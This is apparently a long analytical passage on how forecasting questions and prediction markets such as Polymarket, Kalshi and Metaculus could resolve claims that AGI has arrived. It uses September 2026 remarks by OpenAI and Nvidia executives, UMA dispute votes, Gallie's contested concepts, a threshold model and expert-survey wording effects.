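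Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The company's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at what, and with what tools. Siegler, a technology columnist, thought Brockman was simply using the term for marketing, and complained that AGI was supposedly here while a computer still couldn't automatically get Siegler's mother home from the airport.

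### What the AGI Society compared

The AGI Society published its review on 10 September. Neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, so the society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, measures of how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society also listed established benchmarks for robots, self-driving cars and video games.

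Astra's results were excellent in some areas and middling in others. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, but 57.2%, even with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. That gap is notable because Brockman had singled out this ability as the one that could mark the start of the AGI era.

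Nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests. The society's table uses results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain. These results may not hold for Astra, which is more capable but could still be worse at passing for a person if OpenAI trained it to be more open about being an AI.

The society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. That month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra converted it into a form that a computer could check. Someone arguing that OpenAI has AGI can cite both achievements, but only the conversion is evidence about Astra itself. Brockman did not name a system when he said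 "we're there," so it is unclear whether he meant that Astra is AGI or that OpenAI has it.

The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Anyone who wants to check Brockman's claim must therefore first choose a test, and a critic can reasonably object to the choice. The lack of an accepted test does not show that Astra is not AGI.

### Did an official representative announce it?

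Polymarket's question on OpenAI resolves to yes if the company announces by the end of 2026 that it has created an AGI, and one "official representative" is enough. Kalshi's any-company market requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Applied to the September remarks, the two rules give roughly these answers:

| Words | Speaker and occasion | Polymarket's rule | Kalshi's any-company rule |
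|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is "sort of" here, or "close, at least" | Altman, podcast | No | No |
| "a very AGI-like thing" | Altman, customer preview | No | No, because "AGI-like" is excluded |
| "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" | Brockman, press briefing | Probably not | No |
| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Brockman, press briefing | Disputable | Probably not |
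| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Brockman, press briefing | Disputable | Probably not |
| "AGI has arrived" | Huang, post on X | No, because Nvidia is not OpenAI | Probably not |

Brockman is clearly an official representative of OpenAI, since he is its president and co-founder and was speaking at its own briefing. Fair readers would disagree about whether he announced anything. Under Polymarket's rule, a single representative's statement is enough, but the rule does not specify whether that person has to be speaking for the company.

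A resolver inclined towards yes would argue that the rule accepts one representative's announcement so that nobody has to wait for a corporate statement. Brockman, the company's president, said "we're there" at a product launch and welcomed everyone to the AGI era. The resolver would add that the rule has little reason to mention representatives if this doesn't count. A resolver inclined towards no would point to the words "for me personally" and to the invitation to readers to make up their own minds. They would also note that when the reporter asked about AGI, Brockman talked about contracts and spirituality instead of declaring it.

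The exchange with the reporter probably makes no the better answer, since companies that want to announce something do not usually avoid the question. But he did not deny it either, and people voting in good faith could still choose yes.

Statements by less senior employees may not count as the company's own. In August, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, appeared on a venture capital firm's podcast. The summary of *Did We Already Reach AGI?* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) reports his belief that society may already have entered an AGI era without fully recognising it. "May" is too weak to satisfy any of the rules. If Achiam had stated flatly that OpenAI had built AGI, Polymarket would have had to decide whether a chief futurist represents the company when he appears on someone else's show.

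### Kalshi's list of verbs

Kalshi's any-company rule works better here. It excludes Altman's phrase "AGI-like thing" by name, so resolving the question doesn't depend on what he meant. The rule doesn't list "AGI era" among its exclusions, presumably because nobody anticipated the phrase, but a company can say we are in an AGI era without claiming that anyone has built an AGI system.

Brockman's "we're there" is harder to judge. Answering "we're there" when asked whether something has been reached means that it has, so Brockman told reporters that OpenAI had reached AGI. Axios understood him this way and reported his personal belief that OpenAI "has reached AGI". That phrase contains one of Kalshi's four verbs, but the verb is the journalist's. A rule strict enough to reject "we have developed an AGI-level system" should probably also reject "we're there", which contains neither a listed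 verb nor the term "AGI". Kalshi's separate market on OpenAI accepts only the company as a source, so a newspaper's paraphrase should not count there, although a recording of Brockman might.

Huang's statement was the plainest, but it was about another company's product. Nvidia is publicly traded, so a statement from its chief executive could resolve the any-company market, but only if he claimed that Nvidia itself had AGI. His March remark comes closer to such a claim, since the web address of TechSpot's earlier story includes the words "we've achieved AGI". "We" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity. Kalshi's market was still trading in June, so if it was already open in March, Kalshi did not think that remark was enough to resolve it.

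### Asking the experts and the newspapers

The expert-agreement rule comes from a Manifold market that expired at the end of 2025, but other questions could adopt it. A question using this rule would not have resolved yes in September, because Walsh and Johnson both doubted the claim and ARC Prize said of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The claim's prominent supporters were Brockman and Huang, who would ordinarily count as industry experts but also had a commercial interest in it.

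These replies should not be treated as a poll, because Information Age spoke to only two academics and nobody put a fixed question to a fixed list of people. The two also meant different things. Walsh compared Astra with the full range of human mental abilities and predicted that it would fall short, so a better system could change his mind. Johnson did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI because there was no "sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. She would presumably say the same about a much stronger system until someone produced such a definition, so a resolver should treat her reply as closer to an abstention than a vote for no.

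Polymarket also allows a consensus of credible reporting to settle whether OpenAI made an announcement. Coverage of the briefing varied considerably:

- Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* attributes the claim to the company, in a summary line that has OpenAI saying that Astra "marks the arrival of AGI".
- Constantin attributes it to Brockman, who "told reporters that Astra qualifies".
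- Axios reports his personal belief and adds that he left the decision to users.
- Forlini has him saying only that calling Astra the first AGI would be reasonable.

These outlets agree that Brockman thinks AGI has arrived or nearly so, but they differ on whether OpenAI announced it, which is the market's question. They were also all describing the same briefing, so their stories are not independent confirmations. A resolver who counted headlines would be more likely to say yes than one who read the articles, because headlines leave out "personally" and "I think". Information Age, for example, reports in its headline that OpenAI announced the AGI era, but attributes the claim to Brockman in its first sentence.

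Reporters did not agree on what OpenAI means by AGI either. Fast Company Middle East used the charter's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work". Forlini wrote that OpenAI had once required AGI to do all such work at least as well as people do. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans". Astra could meet one of these definitions but not another.

The stricter press criterion would have been easier to apply, because the journalists all attributed the claim to Brockman or OpenAI rather than asserting it themselves. Coverage of Huang followed the same pattern. For example, the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) uses quotation marks to attribute the claim to him.

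### What the markets did

Kalshi was still quoting prices on an AGI announcement on 21 September, more than two weeks after the briefing, so it had not resolved the market based on the remarks. By early December, the remarks appear to have led to no payout or formal dispute on Kalshi or Polymarket. Polymarket's deadline is 31 December, and a trader who thinks Brockman's words were enough may have to persuade UMA's token holders, who also settled the dispute over Zelensky's suit.

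The remarks also changed what a price on such a market means. Suppose a trader in late September thought there was a 25% chance that voters would accept Brockman's words and, if they didn't, a 4% chance that OpenAI would make a clearer announcement by the deadline. The contract would be worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 28 cents. Of that, 25 cents would come from how voters might interpret a sentence that was already public, and 3 cents from what OpenAI might do next.

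On 21 September, a Kalshi contract on an announcement before October 2028 stood at 77 cents, while one on an announcement before January 2031 stood at 46 cents. These prices cannot both be probabilities of the same event, because any announcement before October 2028 also comes before January 2031, so the later deadline must be at least as likely to be met.

In principle, a trader could have made money from this without any opinion about AI. Buying "yes" on the 2031 contract for 46 cents and "no" on the 2028 contract for about 23 would cost about 69 cents in total. If a company made an announcement before October 2028, the "yes" would pay $1. If none did, the "no" would pay $1 when the 2028 deadline passed, and the "yes" might pay another dollar later. Either way, the trader would receive at least a dollar within about two years, less fees. Kalshi's reading of Brockman's words would not matter,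 as long as it applied the same reading to both contracts.

In a busy market, traders would compete for such a bargain, moving the two prices until it disappeared. It probably survived because few people were trading. The displayed price can be that of the last trade, which may be weeks old, and nobody may still be willing to buy or sell at that price. If the 2031 contract last traded before the Astra launch and the 2028 contract after it, the two prices would reflect different news. In that case, a newspaper that reported a 77% chance of an AGI announcement by October 2028 would be relying on a price that might no longer be available to traders.

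The announcements were less likely to affect the two Metaculus questions, because a developer's statement counts there only if it covers the listed abilities. Neither Brockman nor Huang appears to have said that Astra could explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge or assemble a model Ferrari, which are two of those abilities.

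## Why consensus is a fragile criterion: the argument and the objections

After the September announcements, people who had read the same test results still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. A question that resolves "when there is a consensus that AGI exists" would have stayed open, and nobody could have said whose agreement it was waiting for. A criterion of this kind is fragile if the answer can change with whom the resolver asks, and when, even though the AI systems stay the same. The argument that consensus about AGI is fragile has five premises:

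1. People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI.
2. The people best placed to say that AGI has arrived gain or lose by saying so.
3. People raise their standards for AGI as machines improve.
4. Agreement comes gradually and often in retrospect, so it has no date.
5. Somebody has to decide whether people agree, so the result depends on that person's discretion.

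These premises are not equally strong. People do change their standards, but they don't always raise them. Discretion would be a serious problem for forecasters even if the other four premises were false.

### Agreeing about the system but not the word

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described a class of concepts, including art and democracy, whose use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He introduced them by contrasting two disputes about a painting. A laboratory can settle whether the painter used oils or tempera, because the people arguing agree about what those words mean. But people may agree about every mark on the canvas and still disagree about whether the picture is a work of art. Gallie thought both sides in such a dispute could have respectable arguments and evidence, but that no argument could end it.

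Gallie's main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling, such as relying on speed or on spin. The title belongs to the team that plays best, but there are no points, official judges or fixed seasons. At any moment, the team with the largest and loudest group of supporters is in effect the champion. Supporters of the other teams can admit this and still call their own team the true champions. A consensus about AGI would work in much the same way. A resolver could count the supporters of each definition, but the count would give the minority no reason to change its mind.

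Gallie describes a contested concept as one that people use to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently by importance, and it can take unpredictable new forms. Each side also knows that others use the concept differently. AGI fits this description fairly well. Most people in the field would regard building it as an achievement, and they disagree about how much memory, learning, paid work and physical skill matter.

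Gallie also considered the objection that such disputes merely confuse two concepts. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they may not be competing for the same thing. Gallie replied that they are, provided they model their play on the same exemplar, such as a famous early team, and all accept its authority. *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014) treats this condition as the key to the theory, although other interpreters treat it as less important. Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's account to AGI but leaves open whether AGI meets the condition.

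Nearly every definition of AGI compares machines with people, which makes the human mind the obvious exemplar, but not everyone accepts that human intelligence is general. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, "AGI" may be one label for several concepts, and people could end many of their disputes by using separate words. But that would not help resolve a forecasting question that depends on agreement about the word "AGI".

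In 2023, for example, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. According to Aguilera Briones, people in the dispute that followed largely agreed on what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Moving Goalposts*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a similar exchange about Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. A software developer thought it was probably better than people at many things, but said it could do only about half of the developer's own job. Another participant agreed, adding only that some of the model's problems with running a vending machine had since been fixed. The developer mainly objected to the use of the word "superintelligence", which they thought should mean AI that replaces human labour wholesale.

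The best reply to this premise is that people who seem to disagree about the word often disagree about the facts. Melanie Mitchell pointed out in Scientific American that a machine's score on the SAT or the bar exam does not show whether it is repeating its training data or learning flexibly. Two people who know all of GPT-4's scores may therefore expect different things from it on a new problem, and further tests could show which of them is right. Better evidence would probably settle much of the argument about any given system. But some disagreement would remain, for example about whether physical skill matters, and even a modest minority can prevent a consensus.

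### Judges with something to gain

The people who know most about an unreleased AI system usually work for the company that built it. When OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained an AGI clause, declaring AGI could have cost one company money and saved the other money. Aguilera Briones argues more generally that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, and that this timing can change company valuations and trigger or delay regulation. Aguilera Briones compares this to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if it is technically sound.

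Academics also have a stake in the answer. Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin who was doing AI research when the term "AGI" became popular, told Scientific American that it was in one sense "a pejorative", because it implied that only researchers who aimed at humanlike machines were doing meaningful work. A researcher who resented that might now be slow to agree that those who pursued that goal had succeeded.

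Having an interest does not make someone wrong, and biases might cancel out in a large group if enough members have opposite interests. But whoever chooses the group can decide the answer, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose 70% of experts at AI companies think a system is AGI, and 35% of academics do. A panel with 40% company experts and 60% academics would have 49% in favour, just short of a majority, while an evenly split panel would have 52.5% in favour.

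Reputation is a weaker check on companies' claims about AGI than on claims that can be measured. A car maker that lies about fuel consumption risks exposure when somebody measures it, but AGI has no accepted test, so critics who think a company has declared it too early cannot prove it.

### Standards that move

People in AI have long complained that a problem stops counting as AI once a machine can solve it. They call this the AI effect. The writer Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, called it an "odd paradox" that the fields where useful programs were applied soon absorbed them, leaving AI researchers with only the failures. A shorter version, known as Tesler's theorem, is that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* similarly concludes that the target for machine intelligence "has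 continually moved".

An old prediction gives some support to this. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." Chatbots can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, and few people regard either ability as a sign of AGI.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which the psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits such as personality and morality, which most people think machines lack.

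This shows that news about AI can change what people value in themselves, but it is only indirect evidence about AGI. Participants rated what is essential to being human, not what a machine would need to qualify as AGI, and most definitions of AGI don't require morality or relationships. The experiment also measured ratings just after people read one article, whereas the premise is about changes over years.

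The essay *Summits and Goalposts* calls the usual complaint about moving goalposts "too quick". A climber who reaches an apparent summit and sees a higher peak behind it can reasonably keep climbing. Similarly, when a chess program turned out to be good at nothing else, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. But anyone forecasting a consensus has to predict these changes of mind, whether or not they are reasonable.

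Standards have also fallen. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical abilities once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and then of tasks a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car, which a drop-in remote worker would not need to do. The premise is therefore too strong as people usually state it. Standards for AGI have moved in both directions, which is also a problem for forecasters, as a steady rise would be.

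### When would people agree?

Scientific American quotes Altman as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought AGI was "like a moment in time". A simple model shows why agreement about AGI might not happen at a single moment either, even if everyone knew exactly what each system could do.

Suppose we could measure AI capability on a single scale, and it starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year. Each person has a threshold and says "this is AGI" once capability passes it. The thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people have a threshold between 45 and 75. If everyone's threshold also rises by r points a year, the share of people who say yes after t years is

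S(t) = Φ(((10 − r)t − 60) / 15)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The formula gives these dates:

| Yearly rise in thresholds | 10% say yes | 50% say yes | 90% say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Year 4.1 | Year 6 | Year 7.9 |
| 5 points | Year 8.2 | Year 12 | Year 15.8 |
| 8 points | Year 20.4 | Year 30 | Year 39.6 |
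| 10 points | Never | Never | Never |

Even with fixed thresholds, the date of a "consensus" depends on how large a share must agree. Consensus arrives in year 6 if it requires a simple majority, year 7.9 if it requires 90% and year 9.5 if it requires 99%. If a question doesn't specify the share, two reasonable readings could therefore give resolution dates more than three years apart.

Rising thresholds make a much bigger difference. If they rise by 5 points a year, the majority forms six years later, even though AI improves at the same rate. The exact figure matters a lot, since a rise of 8 points a year delays the majority by another 18 years. At 10 points a year, thresholds rise as fast as AI improves, so a majority never forms. Nobody has measured how fast people's thresholds for AGI rise, or whether they rise at all, so a forecaster has to guess a number that may matter more than the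 speed of AI progress.

Some people would never agree that AGI exists because they reject the term. If they make up a fifth of the population and everyone else has a fixed threshold, a simple majority agrees by about year 6.5, but 90% agreement is impossible.

The model leaves out a good deal. Real systems are too uneven for a single scale to describe properly. People also influence one another, so once a few respected researchers said AGI had arrived, many others might agree within weeks. Agreement would then have a much clearer date, but that date might depend as much on a famous person's blog post as on what AI could do.

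People might also agree only in retrospect. Suppose most experts decide in 2032 that a system from 2029 was the first AGI. A question about whether experts would agree by the end of 2030 would have resolved to no, even though they later dated AGI to 2029. Brockman predicted something like this when he said that people would later date the creation of AGI to about September 2026.

One could object that a gradual change can still have a date if people agree on a convention. Children grow up gradually, but the law lets them vote from a particular birthday. Similarly, a question could resolve on the day a regular poll of experts first shows a majority for yes. This would remove much of the vagueness, but the date would still not be very precise. With fixed thresholds, the share who say yes grows by about 27 percentage points a year around the midpoint. A poll of 100 people has a margin of error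 of about 10 points, so the result could easily cross 50% four months early or late by chance. If thresholds rose by 5 points a year, the share would grow half as fast and the error could be about nine months.

### Who decides that people agree

A poll needs someone to run it, and most recognition criteria do not provide for a poll. They require a consensus but leave the resolver to determine whether one exists. Polymarket's market on Zelensky's suit shows what can happen as a result.

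Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rule that the market would resolve to yes if someone photographed or filmed Zelensky in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, according to "a consensus of credible reporting". After the NATO summit, many newspapers described his outfit as a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that about $138 million of the $242 million in trading took place in the last six days, when the market should already have been settled. The photographs were public by then, so the traders were betting on the ruling rather than on what Zelensky would wear.

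UMA's token holders voted three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Dispute | Winning answer | Share of votes | Share for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market resolved to no on 8 July. The Defiant reports that it had first resolved to yes, but all three votes were for no, so "yes" was probably only a proposal that somebody disputed.

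The voters agreed almost completely, but the rule required a consensus of the press. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. Tailors, the public and newspapers could therefore each have reached a consensus without all three agreeing.

However, the ruling was consistent with UMA's decision in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, and people who knew of that decision could predict the later one. According to Polymarket Guide, "yes" never traded above 20 cents in the final period. This consistency is useful to traders, but voters can follow their own earlier ruling without checking what newspapers had written.

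A vote of 93% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by picking the faces that most others will pick. The system often works because the truth is the obvious choice. When the dispute is about the meaning of a word, there may be no obvious choice, and voters may look to precedent or to the largest token holders.

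*SoK* found that the top five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%, which was enough to pass a vote. The Defiant put the total value of UMA's tokens at only $95 million, far less than the suit market's volume of $242 million. Volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so the winnings were smaller than that, but someone could still conceivably have made more from a false ruling than they would have lost if the tokens had fallen in value. The Defiant found no proof that anyone had done this, and UMA's co-founder denied it. In a DL News article by Craig, UMA's side argued that voters have "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules" for the sake of the system's long-term health. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of deciding what is true is open to manipulation.

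Other ordinary words have caused similar trouble. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's American platform would go "live" by the end of the year. The company had opened it to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted. Although Polymarket knew what it had launched and for whom, the question still went to a vote. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a larger dispute about whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent" end to hostilities. By then, nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

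Some good evidence indicates that resolvers have less freedom than these cases suggest. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected about 140,000 Polymarket events and found that traders had disputed only 558 of them. They then gave five language models with web search the rules for 259 disputes that had reached a final ruling, and asked them to decide each case using only information from before the ruling. The best model agreed with UMA in 232 cases, or 89.58%, and the worst in 71.43%. If the token holders had been deciding arbitrarily, the models could hardly have matched them so often.

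This objection probably holds for most disputes. But some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training, and Wen and colleagues give no score for answering "no" every time, which might also have done well. Agreement also seems to depend on the subject. *SoK* cites another study in which language models correctly answered 99.7% of Polymarket's sports questions but only 84.3% of its political ones. A question about whether the world agrees that AGI has arrived is surely more like the political questions than the sports ones.

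### Recessions and planets

Scientists and economists settle some vague questions by expert agreement, and forecasters use the results. In December 2008, for example, the recession committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The committee normally requires a recession to last more than a few months, but it made an exception for the two-month collapse of early 2020 because it was so deep and widespread.

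In August 2006, members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) voted in Prague to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so it became a dwarf planet. Only a few hundred of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, and some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet.

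These examples show that a question can rely on expert judgement without being fragile, but not that it can rely on consensus, because neither body waited for one. Both bodies have known members and a procedure for reaching decisions, so an economist who disagrees with the committee or an astronomer who disagrees with the vote can still say what the official answer is. The IAU also decided Pluto's status by adopting three conditions and applying them, rather than by asking members for their impressions, so its vote produced something closer to a capability criterion.

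An AGI committee could work in a similar way, but it would start with several disadvantages. The recession committee uses employment and income figures that the government already publishes, while an AGI committee might depend on companies for access to their best systems. The recession committee's economists also rarely stand to gain or lose billions of dollars from the month they choose. And their committee has been dating recessions since 1978, so people know what to expect from it, whereas the panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had no such record. A good AGI committee is still possible, but a question that relies on one should name it, and there is no obvious candidate today.

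### Would real AGI be obvious?

A common reply to these worries is that AGI will be so impressive that nobody will need a definition. In the comments on *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the moderator dreev took this view of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Dreev called it "incomprehensible machine gods" and said "We'll know this when we see it", because either everyone would die or humanity would cure death. Another trader objected that the superintelligence markets in question used a very different definition.

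Dreev is right that some systems would end the disagreement. In the threshold model, 99.6% of people say yes by year 10 if thresholds stay fixed. The disagreement might also be brief if AI improved very quickly. Agreement rises from 10% to 90% over about 38 points of progress, which takes nearly four years at 10 points a year but less than eight months at 60. Someone who expects AI to go from clearly below human ability to far above it within a few months can reasonably worry less about definitions.

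But forecasting questions usually ask when AGI will arrive, or whether it will arrive by some date. The answer then depends on the first system that qualifies, which is likely to be a borderline case, rather than the overwhelming one that comes later. Knowing that everyone will agree by 2040 is little help to a trader who bet on 2030. And if thresholds rise by 5 points a year, only about 25% of people say yes in year 10 to a system that nearly everyone would have accepted if thresholds had stayed fixed.

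### Lists of tests need judges too

Defenders of recognition criteria can also point out that capability lists ultimately depend on somebody's judgement. Both Metaculus questions do, because they use loose phrases such as "sufficiently similar". Adding more tests can make resolution less reliable. If two fair resolvers would agree about each of four tests 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they would agree about all four only 81% of the time. A single question on which they would agree 90% of the time would be more reliable.

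Clearer rules may also prevent fewer disputes than one would hope. Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict from a market's rules whether traders would later dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the rules, such as conflicting reports and delays in official confirmation. The low accuracy may be partly because the models were poor at spotting problems in the wording, but the result still suggests that careful drafting may not be enough.

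Capability tests and consensus criteria nevertheless require different decisions from the resolver. A resolver can check whether a system scored 90% on an exam and ask for another run if the result is close. But to decide whether experts agree about AGI, the resolver must first choose the experts and decide how many are enough, and more tests of the system will not help with either choice.

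## What an ambiguous target does to forecasts

Forecasters enter a number long before any resolver chooses the experts or grades the tests. If the rules leave the target open, each forecaster decides what the question means, and the site combines their answers into one figure. That figure can mislead even if every forecaster judges AI progress well.

### Averaging answers to different questions

Suppose a question asks whether AGI will exist by 2030 but doesn't define AGI. Half the forecasters take it to mean a system that does well on a broad set of exams, and give that an 80% chance. The other half take it to mean a system that could do any office job, and give that a 20% chance. The average forecast is 50%, a probability that no forecaster gave to either event.

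These forecasters may agree completely about AI. If asked about each system separately, they might all say 80% for the exams and 20% for the office jobs. A reader who saw their answers split between 20% and 80% would wrongly conclude that they were deeply divided. Ambiguity can also hide a real disagreement. An optimist thinking of office jobs and a pessimist thinking of exams might both enter 50%.

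The average also scores badly. On Brier's scale, where lower is better, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.50. If the site asked two separate questions, the forecasters could expect to score 0.32 on each if their beliefs were accurate, because their answers would include information that the combined forecast loses.

The average can also change without anyone changing their mind about AI. If a popular article persuades more forecasters to adopt the easy definition, so that 70% of the group uses it, the average rises to 62%. A median can jump much further. In a group of 101 forecasters, with 51 answering 20% and 50 answering 80%, one person switching to the easy definition would move the median from 20% to 80%. Real answers are more spread out, so the jump would usually be smaller.

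### Two wordings, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how much wording can matter. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Some answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered questions about "full automation of labor", which requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

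Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, with these results:

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The dates are 69 years apart, even though the two events, taken literally, are nearly the same. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar pattern in 2016, when researchers put an even chance of full automation 122 years away, also much later than HLMI.

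Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", although Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is not limited to intellectual tasks. Others may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

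The format of the question mattered too. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and the other half when its probability would reach certain levels. The definition was the same, but the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts.

News reports often focused on the 13-year shift in the HLMI date since the 2022 survey. That shift is probably real, because both surveys combined the two formats. But it is smaller than the effect of the format and much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations, so the date itself, 2047, deserves much less confidence than the direction of the shift.

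The 2023 survey is now mostly of historical interest as a forecast of AI progress. Its respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 2024 survey in the same series and describes the results as "sooner than we thought". The 2024 respondents' median date for solving such a problem was still about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

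Forecasts of "HLMI" from different surveys are also hard to compare because researchers have used the abbreviation for different targets. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and their respondents saw an even chance of this around 2040 to 2050. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A line joining these results on a chart would partly reflect the change in definition.

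Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues mixed up some of these targets even in a specialist review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026. At one point they describe Grace and colleagues' result for "every task" with Müller and Bostrom's phrase "most human professions". They also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, a misreading that Grace and colleagues suspected among their own respondents. Language models drafted most of the review, so these errors may be weak evidence of how human experts read the question, but several researchers checked the text without catching them.

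AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, has also published a reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, that pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. It suggests reporting that the median expert sees a 20% chance of automating "all tasks or occupations" by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is a sensible way to average out the effect of wording if the two questions describe the same event and neither wording is better. But if respondents were thinking of different events, the pooled dates apply to neither. The reanalysis does show how widely the answers varied, with the middle half of experts giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048.

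### Forecasting the resolver

Ambiguity also distorts market prices, because a resolver, like a company announcing AGI, can say yes or no wrongly. Take a trader with a definite idea of AGI who thinks it has probability p of arriving by the deadline. If the resolver says yes with probability a when it has arrived, and with probability b when it has not, the chance of a yes is

P(yes) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

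Suppose p is 40%. Two resolvers with different habits would give these results:

| | Lenient resolver | Strict resolver |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes if AGI has arrived | 80% | 60% |
| Says yes if it has not | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of a yes ruling | 41% | 27% |
| Lowest and highest possible chance | 15% to 80% | 5% to 60% |

The trader should pay up to 41 cents for a $1 contract with the lenient resolver and 27 cents with the strict one, even though the chance of AGI is 40% in both cases. The lenient price is close to 40 cents only because the resolver's errors nearly cancel. It misses true cases worth 8 percentage points and counts false ones worth 9.

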